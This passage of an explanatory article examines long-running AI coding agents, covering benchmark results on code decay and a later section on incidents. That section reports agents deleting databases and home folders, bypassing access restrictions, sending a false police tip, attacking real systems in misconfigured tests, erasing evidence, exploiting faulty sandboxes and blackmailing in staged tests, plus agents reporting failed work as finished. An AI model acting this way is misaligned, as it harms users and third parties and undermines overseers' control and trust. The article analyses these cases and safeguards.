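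A reader who replied to Witkin thought those results supported the chart, since some critics had predicted that the trend would not extend beyond software. That is a reasonable point about the trend, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to leave an agent alone with a particular job, because the starting points differ so much.

The AI companies' own figures have intensified the dispute. In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on work assigned by its employees than on the tasks in METR's original set, which are easier to do and to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimated METR horizons for the same models. At 80% reliability, the METR estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon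 grew far more slowly between June and October than would be expected from the METR trend.

Those ratios are probably larger than METR's actual measurements would give. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from the models' scores on Epoch's capabilities index, so they include any error in the conversion. The ratios also depend on whose working times are used. If OpenAI's figure is based on how long its own staff would take, METR's finding that engineers who knew the code were 5 to 18 times faster could account for much of a 33-fold gap. That would leave a factor of about two to seven for messier work and errors in the extrapolation.

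The slower growth is harder to explain away, because a constant difference between the two groups of people wouldn't affect it. But four months is short, and employees can change the mix of work they assign as they learn what a model can do. If they give better models harder jobs, the success rate could stay flat even as the models improve.

*Benchmarking Real Work* proposes a way to collect messier tasks without making every judgement from scratch. An engineer would save a copy of the project and a rough description of the work before starting an ordinary job. Afterwards, an AI model would turn the finished work into a precise task and grading conditions. Having just solved the problem, the engineer could check these quickly or grade an agent's attempt directly. The method might favour agents that solve the problem the way the engineer did, and the precise task would leave out some of the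 uncertainty that made the original work hard.

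## What happens to code that agents keep extending: SlopCodeBench

METR scores an agent's work once, and nobody then has to build on the code. But most software has to change, often in ways its first developers didn't expect, so an agent could finish every subtask and still leave code that makes the next one harder. Carlini's compiler showed signs of this, with new features repeatedly breaking old ones, but neither Carlini nor Cursor measured how code quality changed over time. SlopCodeBench, named after "slop", slang for low-quality AI output, is an attempt to measure this.

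### How the benchmark works

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems with a total of 196 stages. The agent builds a first version from an empty folder, then extends its code at each later stage to meet new requirements. Each stage starts a new session with no memory of the earlier ones, so the agent's only record of its previous work is the code itself. Some other benchmarks start from a human project or replace the agent's code with a reference solution between steps, so the agent never has to deal with its own early decisions.

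The requirements describe only what the program must do when someone uses it, and the agent chooses the internal structure. The agent never sees the tests, which are used to score each stage in three ways. The strict score requires the program to pass every test, including those from earlier stages. The isolated score counts only the new stage's tests. The core score counts only tests of behaviour that the requirements state or show explicitly.

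Two further scores measure the quality of the code, whether or not it works. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function gets a weight,

*weight* = *C* × √*L*

where *L* is its number of lines and *C* is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of branch points plus one. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with *C* above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with *C* = 16, which weighs 160, and eight functions of 16 lines with *C* = 5, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 160/320, or 0.5.

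### A search tool in five stages

One of the problems is a tool for searching source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or a text pattern.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too. A rule that names no language applies to all three.
3. Search by code structure, for example for every call to a certain function, whatever its arguments.
4. Automatically fix what the search finds.
5. Search Go, Rust and Java files too.

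These stages are real, but the following mistake is invented. In stage 2, the agent writes the list of languages into the program twice, once in a table that matches file extensions to languages and once as the default for rules that name no language. All the tests pass because two identical lists behave like one. In stage 5, a new session adds Go, Rust and Java to the table but overlooks the default. A rule that names Go works, but a rule that looks for "TODO:" in every language now skips all Go files without an error message.

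No test in stage 2 could have caught this, because the tool didn't yet have to support Go. Using one list in both places would have prevented it.

For example, in forge, a problem about managing computing resources, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. At first it used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the end it had handwritten code that handled each of seven options twice, once for the form "--role admin" and once for "--role=admin". Code like this can work correctly, but changing how the program reads options now takes up to fourteen edits.

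### Results by stage and by model

None of the 15 models in the paper passed every test in every stage of any problem. This partly reflects how strict the standard is, since one failed test at any stage rules out the whole problem. GPT-5.5, the best model, passed all of a stage's new tests 28% of the time. An agent with an independent 28% chance at each stage would complete a five-stage problem less than 0.2% of the time.

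The share of solutions that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% in the first stage to 35.5% in the last, while the cost per stage more than doubled. The pass rate on error handling fell from 80.1% to 62.2%, but the rate on tests of finer detail fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%. Some of the decline may come from the scoring, because if an agent crashes partway through a problem, all the remaining stages count as failures.

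Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, has a results page called *SlopCode Bench* that includes newer models, though not Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The last row of the table gives averages for 473 open-source Python projects that Orlanski and colleagues analysed for comparison.

| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
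| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Human projects | | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Strict scores have barely moved since GPT-5.5, which GPT-6 Astra leads by three stages out of 196. Astra's code is less verbose than the average human project, but its erosion rises to 0.70 at medium effort, so the newer models aren't consistently tidier. The verbosity scores may also be unreliable, because Snorkel AI lists 83% of the lines in Astra's code as matching a wasteful pattern, yet Astra's verbosity, which includes those lines, is 16%.

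In SlopCodeBench, erosion rose during 77% of agent runs and verbosity during 75.5%. Human projects often get worse too, with erosion rising in 53% of them and verbosity in 68%. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grows five times as fast in agents' code, but they compare a stage, which can add a large part of a small program, with a sampled commit to a project that may have a million lines. The difference in overall level between agent and human code is better evidence, although the human sample includes only maintained projects, and people may have abandoned the messiest ones.

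### Does messy code cause the failures?

*Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper* (2026), a response to an earlier version with 20 problems, accepts the findings but questions what they measure. The findings have held up well, with erosion rising in 80% of runs in the earlier version and 77% in the larger one. It is less clear that messy code makes later stages fail.

The paper's figures give little support for that. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate in the next stage is −0.018, practically zero. Erosion slightly predicts a higher cost, with a correlation of 0.167. The number of lines predicts both better, but programs are longest in the later stages, which may also be harder for other reasons.

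An experiment with prompts also suggests that messy structure is not the main cause of failure. Orlanski and colleagues told agents to avoid a list of bad habits, such as oversized functions and needless checks. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

Structure could still matter despite this result, for at least two reasons. Eight stages may be too few for bad structure to do much harm, since many real projects go through hundreds of changes. The scores may also fail to measure the kind of mess that causes problems. The duplicated list in the search tool caused a bug, yet it would hardly affect either score.

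A more direct way to measure how much harm the earlier code does would be to give an agent the same late stage twice, once with its own code and once with a clean version written by an expert. This would have to be a side experiment, because the benchmark never replaces the agent's code, which would break the chain of decisions it is meant to study.

### Horthy's case against unattended agents

Dex Horthy, founder of the developer-tools company HumanLayer, thinks agents are very good at well-defined tasks but still ruin a codebase if they work on it unattended through a long series of changes. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*, published in September 2026 to promote a conference talk by Horthy, sets out his argument. Tests catch many faults but miss what he calls "taste failures", such as a needlessly complicated design. Agents then imitate the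 code they find, so one poor decision leads to others like it.

Horthy's new evidence is a small run of SlopCodeBench, with six problems and 30 stages. Fable and Sol each passed 10 stages on the strict score, and two runs of Kimi K3 passed eight and seven. Every model accumulated defects as the problems went on. Horthy acknowledges that the sample is too small to be conclusive, and a summary by Tabbit says each model had only one run. Tabbit also lists the six problems. Snorkel AI rates four of them as easy, compared with a third of the full set, which probably helps explain why the scores are about twice those on the full benchmark. Defects also accumulate partly because of the strict scoring, which counts a fault from one stage again in every later stage until the agent fixes it.

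The evidence that agents mainly copy the bad patterns around them is even weaker. If they did, programs that started out tidier should have decayed more slowly. In the prompt experiment they mostly decayed at the same rate, even though the agents received the advice again at every stage. Only GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish.

HumanLayer also ran a lightly supervised "software factory" on its own software for three or four months, leaving questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. The code grew to 30,000–40,000 lines, including four processes that communicated through a tangle of channels, and the company abandoned all of it. ZenML's *Engineering the Software Factory* (2026) dates the experiment to July 2025, before the release of any model in the table above. The account of what went wrong with the agents of that time is believable, but there was no comparison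 project, and start-ups also throw away first versions that people wrote.

Horthy has a commercial interest in the conclusion. HumanLayer sells a platform on which engineers use agents while keeping control of the design, and it would presumably have fewer customers if agents could manage the design themselves. The article discloses that Horthy is promoting the business. This is a reason to give more weight to SlopCodeBench than to the company's own story, but not to dismiss the argument, since HumanLayer lost months of work to the failed experiment.

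### Gorman's "silent failing"

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, makes a stronger claim in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026). He argues that when agents really have run for days without help, it is usually because their code is broken and nobody has noticed. An agent reports success on a subtask that failed, the next subtask builds on the fault, and the run continues.

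Gorman mentions three pieces of evidence. The first is mutation testing, in which a program adds small errors to the code and reruns the tests to see whether they fail. If the tests still pass, they would also miss a real error of that kind. This is a good way to find weak tests, but it can't show that the original code is wrong. Gorman gives no figures for it.

The other two are Cursor's browser, which displayed real pages, and Anthropic's C compiler, which built a version of Linux that booted, so Gorman's claim that they "didn't work" is too strong. Their failures weren't all silent, either. The browser's build errors were obvious to anyone who tried to compile it, and Carlini published the compiler's limitations. The slow SQLite query is a better example of a silent failure, because it was discovered only when an outsider timed it.

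There is better evidence of silent failure than Gorman's examples. In *RepoRescue*, some repaired projects passed their tests but failed in realistic use. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Astra submitted each stage as finished, but about 84% of the stages failed at least one hidden test. That figure overstates how often Astra got something new wrong, because some failures involve edge cases the agent had to infer and others carry over from earlier stages. Still, about 31% of stages failed at least one core test, and core tests cover only explicit requirements.

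Some long runs also fail in ways that are easy to notice. The programmer Armin Ronacher let OpenAI's models work for 35 hours on a new variant of Python. They used about 4 billion tokens and produced nothing of value.

Gorman also writes that there is no corroborated evidence of reliable long runs anywhere, and doubts there ever will be with this kind of technology. Whether the first claim is true depends on how strictly "reliable" is defined. Cursor's three-week run on chip programs arguably counts, because a benchmark could check the results. The doubt about the future doesn't follow from the examples, which mainly show that faults remain when nothing in the agent's loop can detect them. A better verifier could detect them without a different kind of model.

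### Separating the coder from the tester

Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory have tried to build such a verifier into the loop. Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, describe a system that runs an existing coding agent in three separate roles, over and over:

1. The planner reads the requirements and the latest test report, then picks at most three priorities. Blocking faults and regressions come first, but each plan should also add a small new feature. The planner lists working features that must not break, and can't edit the code.
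2. The developer carries out the plan and tests its work along the way. It is the only role that can change the project, and its own claim to have finished doesn't settle anything.
3. The tester examines a frozen copy that it can't edit. It accepts a requirement as met only if a record, such as a screenshot or a replay of the program in use, supports this. Everything else goes into the report as a gap for the next planner.

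The same model fills all three roles, with no access to the benchmark's scores or hidden tests in any of them. Yan and colleagues compared three rounds of this process with a single ordinary run of the same agent on three benchmarks. The tasks are to build playable games in GameCraft-Bench, to write difficult programs or make code faster in FrontierSWE, and to recreate an existing program in ProgramBench.

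| Agent and model | GameCraft-Bench score | FrontierSWE win rate | ProgramBench tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 49.6 → 71.5 | 44% → 71% | 60.4% → 66.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9 → 49.0 | 25% → 44% | 45.3% → 57.6% |
| Pi, MiniMax-M3 | 42.2 → 58.8 | 35% → 64% | 35.8% → 52.7% |

The nine relative gains in the table average 52.25%. The rise from 25% to 44%, for example, counts as a gain of 76%. The gains vary a lot, and the smallest was 10%, for GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench.

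Three rounds also involve more work than one, so comparing them with a single run would be unfair. On GameCraft-Bench, Yan and colleagues therefore told the ordinary GPT-5.5 agent to continue for two more passes, which raised its score from 49.6 to 58.2. The version with separate planning and testing roles reached 71.5. It had already reached 64.8 after two rounds, with fewer tokens than the ordinary agent used in three passes. So the separate roles seem to help beyond giving the agent more time. Withholding the tester's findings from the planner lowered the score by 6.3 points.

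Making the developer start from an empty project in every round lowered the score by 7.9 points, so over three rounds the agent's earlier code helped more than it hurt. This is weak evidence against Horthy's argument, which concerns much longer sequences of changes.

### Seventy rounds of one game

For a longer test, Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol build a first-person shooter called Fusepoint from a written description of a five-minute bomb-disposal mission. The system ran for several days and more than 70 rounds. People restored network and API access when it failed but did not plan, code or test. The researchers describe the result as complete and playable, with a coherent story and working combat.

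By round 70 the tester had recorded 81 issues, of which 65 were closed and 16 were still open. Seventeen had been reopened because a later change broke something that had worked. The system was catching some of its own regressions, which partly answers Gorman. We can't tell how many it missed, since the tester runs on the same model as the developer and may miss the same problems.

None of the scores measures maintainability. GameCraft-Bench bases 70% of its score on a game's depth of content, art and presentation, and the other two benchmarks also score what the software does. A game could score very well with all its logic in one enormous function. The number of reopened issues comes closest to measuring maintainability, but a single total doesn't show whether changes became riskier as the code grew.

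The game's requirements, including 18 enemies and two endings, were also fixed from round 1, so the planner never had to handle an unexpected one like Go files in the search tool. Harness-of-Harness therefore doesn't answer Horthy's objection. A fairer test would be to run it on SlopCodeBench, or to ask a new agent to add a two-player mode to Fusepoint and see how much of the existing code it has to rewrite.

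## Agents that exceeded their instructions

In SlopCodeBench, an agent can damage only its own code. Agents in ordinary use can often also reach live databases, personal files and other people's websites, and the person who approves the overall goal never sees most of the steps towards it. Anthropic counts about ten actions per prompt in Claude Code, and any of them can serve the goal but still break a limit that the person cares about.

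Suppose an agent is adding password reset to a site overnight and has to make every test pass. The site sends each address at most one email a minute, so that nobody can flood a stranger's inbox. The tests fail because they need three emails in quick succession. The agent removes the limit without showing the change to the developer, who would have refused it. The tests then pass, and in the morning she finds a password reset that works. This is a small example of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want and not just what they wrote down.

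### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Every subtask is an instrumental goal, including creating the token table in the password reset. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that some instrumental goals would appear in almost any capable goal-seeking system. One of his examples is a robot built only to play chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because it would play better with them. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

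The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a more general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. The argument applies even if the agent isn't hostile to people and doesn't value survival for its own sake.

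Both described hypothetical systems that plan well and pursue their goals consistently. A real coding agent may not notice that something would be useful, or may have been trained to leave it alone. The best-known evidence of self-preservation in language models comes from staged tests. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios in 2025, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen nothing like this in real deployments, but advised caution about giving models sensitive information and little oversight.

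The incidents below involve the more modest goal of getting past an obstacle to an assigned task. An agent that breaks a limit isn't necessarily pursuing an instrumental goal. It is if it removes the email limit because the limit makes the tests fail. If it deletes the table of users because it confused that table with a test table, it has made a mistake. If it sends test emails to real customers because nobody told it which addresses were safe, its instructions were unclear.

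Better models don't help equally with all three problems. A more capable agent should confuse fewer tables and correctly guess more of what people left unsaid. But it will also be better at finding ways around obstacles, so that problem could grow unless its training changes too.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the SaaStr community for software founders, spent several days building an app with an agent from Replit, a browser-based service that writes and hosts programs. Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from his posts on X.

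The goal was to build a working app around a database of business contacts. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing without his permission. The agent queried the database and got nothing back, which was apparently a misleading result. It then ran a command that altered the live database and wiped records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin noticed the loss, and the agent admitted it when he asked. It also told him, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

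The freeze was explicit, so unclear instructions can't explain this. The deletion looks like an error, since an app for looking up contacts is useless without them. Breaking the freeze is harder to classify, because if the agent was treating the database as broken, repairing it would have served the goal, but the freeze prohibited the repair.

The agent wrote that it had "panicked". That is weak evidence, because a language model's explanation of its own behaviour can be plausible but have little to do with the actual cause. The freeze instruction may also have dropped out of the agent's context window, as early instructions sometimes do in long sessions. It is unclear from Lemkin's posts which of these happened.

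Lemkin also complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. His instruction was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. Separating the databases protects the live data whether the agent ignored the freeze, forgot it or misread the query.

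### Codex and the home folder

In mid-July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files while working in Codex. It-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that the investor Matt Shumer lost almost everything on his Mac and the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database. Both men found the damage themselves and were surprised by it.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, investigated a handful of reports of Codex deleting users' files and published an explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full access mode and were running Codex without automatic review of its actions or a sandbox, which confines an agent to certain files and connections. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal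 folder, but made what Sottiaux calls "an honest mistake" and deleted the personal folder instead.

Sottiaux's statement doesn't explain how the two folders got mixed up. One way it could happen is this:

1. The agent wants to test a program without touching the user's own settings.
2. It changes HOME to a temporary folder, so that the program stores its files there.
3. It finishes the test and starts a new command to delete whatever folder HOME names.
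4. The change applied only to the earlier command. HOME names the user's real folder again, and the agent deletes that.

In this account, the agent's goal was to finish an ordinary coding or cleanup job, and the obstacle was that it needed a clean place to work. A simple error would explain this well, because losing the user's files doesn't help with any job a developer is likely to assign.

The HOME error explains Lemos's case much less well. Deleting a personal folder would not normally destroy a production database, which usually runs on another machine. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that Sol had decided to run "destructive integration tests" without being asked. These tests check whether the parts of a program work together, and they often empty the database first so that every test starts from the same state. Sol may have mistaken the live database for a test copy,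 or it may have identified it correctly but had no instruction to leave it alone. Sottiaux said only that the HOME error was the most common pattern, and Aident AI's *How to Prevent Codex from Deleting Files* warns against assuming that every report has the same cause.

Vaughan adds that every reported deletion happened in full access mode, with no sandbox. This is a good reason to use the sandbox, but it is unsurprising, since a working sandbox would block most deletions outside the project. It also doesn't show how often full access leads to deletions. Sottiaux called such incidents extremely rare, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), but gave no count of deletions or sessions.

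Other models have made similar errors. In December 2025 an instance of Claude Code meant to delete three project folders but also included the symbol for the user's home folder in the command. Willison (2025) quotes the diagnosis, which another Claude wrote after reading the log. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of GPT-5.4 describes asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from one project and losing about 700 gigabytes from the main drive. In a later report, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger says one such session with GPT-6 Sol cost more than $10,000. These are single users' accounts, but they make it unlikely that the problem was confined to one model or setting.

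### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, sorts actions Claude took on real websites during tests and internal use into four groups. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, reached data that the owner had restricted to people with a token or a paid account, and used an outside service to get around the limits of its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

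In the restricted-data cases, Claude needed certain information to complete a task, but a rule limited who could have it. Claude found another way to get the data. Anthropic noticed this while reviewing its own records and describes the real-world impact as minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling most of the behaviour in the report "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

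An instrumental goal is the best of the three explanations for these cases. Getting the data directly helped with the task, and access to data is a small example of the resources on Bostrom's list. But nothing in the report suggests that Claude sought access for later use or had any aim beyond the task.

It is less clear whether Claude recognised the restrictions as rules. Developers want an agent that repairs software after an API change to look for another way to get the data when a request fails because the address has moved. A refusal because the data costs money can look much like a technical fault to the agent. Outsiders would need the transcripts to tell whether Claude misread the refusals or understood them and continued anyway.

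The best-documented case doesn't fit the pattern, because the agent had no apparent obstacle to work around. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, one of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude chose a task that suited the page but involved lying to the police. It filled in the site's form to say that it might have information about a case.

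The instructions seem mostly to blame. They called for realistic tasks on live pages, and Anthropic evidently hadn't prevented Claude from sending what it wrote. But the instructions don't entirely excuse Claude for sending a false murder tip, since a person with the same assignment would know not to.

The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after Claude had sent it.

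### When the agent has the wrong facts

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the open internet.

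The false description explains much of the agents' behavior, since they had been assigned to attack a simulated system. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of the phrase "going rogue" who said that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". But correcting the instructions might not have prevented the attacks. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still attacked them.

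Anthropic also reports that the models never strayed from the exercises and never tried to hide what they had done. It doesn't call their behavior "agentic misalignment", a term it reserves for models that follow their own motivation against a user's instructions. The claim about hiding covers only these four incidents. Fortune reports that in separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running on a Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and erased the evidence. Erasing evidence is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom worried about, because it would help with almost any goal that people might interrupt.

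It also took a long time to find all four incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The fourth, from January 2026, was found in August in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then ran automated checks on about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. This is reassuring about Anthropic's own tests if Claude is good at spotting such behaviour in its own transcripts. Few companies that use coding agents could search on a scale close to this.

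### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October, partly because the model exceeded its instructions. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

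The news reports don't establish how often the model overstepped or what OpenAI would have accepted, so the case is hard to compare with the incidents above. The decision does suggest that a new version can overstep more than the one before it, even if it is more capable. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

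### Which safeguards would have helped

The table gives a rough judgement of how five common safeguards would have worked in four of the cases.

| Safeguard | Replit's database | Codex's HOME error | Claude and restricted data | The police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Yes, by denying changes to live data | Yes, by denying access outside the project | Partly, with a list of approved sites | Yes, by letting it read pages but not submit forms |
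| Isolated environment | Yes, with a copy of the database | Yes | Yes, but the task may have needed the live site | Yes, with saved copies of pages |
| Reversible actions | Yes, and a rollback did restore the data | Yes, with a backup stored elsewhere | No | No |
| Training to stop and ask | Probably | Probably not, because the agent saw no problem | Yes | Perhaps |
| Human approval | Probably | Only if the person spotted the error | Probably | Yes |

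Permissions and isolation are the most effective safeguards because they don't depend on the agent's judgement. Aident AI, which sells software for working with agents, recommends letting Codex write only to the project folder, turning off network access unless the task needs it, and requiring approval for anything outside those limits. These restrictions also prevent some useful work, since an agent that can't reach the live database can't repair it overnight.

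Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing, as it did in the misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports finding other faulty sandboxes that its models had made use of, without harming outside systems. It has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations after the October report.

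Making an agent's actions reversible limits the damage without slowing the agent much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system designed for coding agents. On 112 routine tasks, it interrupted users less often than the usual setup, and the agents succeeded equally often. This works only for changes the user controls, so it cannot retract a false tip that an agent has sent or undo its reading of another organisation's data.

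Training has to deal with the remaining cases, in which the agent needs broad access and nobody is watching. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and some evidence suggests that training can help. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on one of the company's safety reports, lists a destructive-action rate of 18–25% for Claude Mythos Preview in one set of Claude Code tests, down from 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. In these tests, the researchers wrote the start of the model's response to push it towards destructive actions, so ordinary rates should be far lower.

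In Anthropic's monitoring, Mythos Preview got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Even a rate this low can add up, because agents produce many responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and responses were independent, about 1% of 100-response runs would include a workaround, and a company that started 100 such runs a day could expect about one a day.

Stopping too readily is also a problem. Claude already asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, and each question in an unattended run may mean hours of waiting. It seems most useful to train the agent to distinguish a fault, which it should try to fix, from a refusal, which it should report.

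Human approval is the weakest of the five in practice, although it looks strong in the table. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests, so many probably don't read each one closely. Someone approving the fortieth request of the afternoon could easily miss that a routine-looking command to delete a temporary folder names the wrong folder. Approval should work better when the agent asks rarely and only about irreversible actions.

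### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), then at the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people increase as they give an agent more control. They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model picks which tools to run, and above that it decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without constraints set by people.

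Their main worry is safety, because a system that can run any code it writes might override the controls people have put on it. They also cite a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported a large Soviet missile attack, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They don't oppose agents in general, but they recommend clear levels of autonomy, reliable human control, and ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits.

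The phrase "without constraints" is important because every coding agent writes and runs new code. A ban on that alone would cover nearly every system discussed so far. With the qualification, Codex comes close to the top level in full access mode but not in a sandbox.

The incidents support part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument. The Codex deletions happened where users had removed the constraints, and the cybersecurity tests show that an agent can do harm when people wrongly believe the constraints are in place. But an agent's access seems to matter at least as much as how long it works alone. Carlini's sixteen agents ran in an endless loop for two weeks with nobody approving their actions, but they worked in containers with no internet access, and the worst reported accident was that one of them stopped its own loop. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database even though he was talking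 to it throughout the project. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly reply that a container is a constraint set by people, which would put Carlini's agents outside their ban.

That leaves less disagreement than the paper's title suggests. The alternative is graded autonomy, in which people give an agent more freedom for some work than for other work. Feng and colleagues point out that a developer can change how much freedom an agent has without changing the model. For the password reset, she might let the agent edit and test a copy of the site all night, require it to ask before touching the live database, and forbid it from contacting real customers. This seems better than setting one level of autonomy for the whole job, since most of the work is harmless and easy to undo.

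A weakness of graded autonomy is that somebody has to list the risky actions in advance. Removing the email limit in the password reset would probably not be on the list, because it is just an edit to the project's code. Claude's use of an outside service to get around its web tool raises the same difficulty. The agent was free to visit websites, and only the reason for this visit made it a problem.
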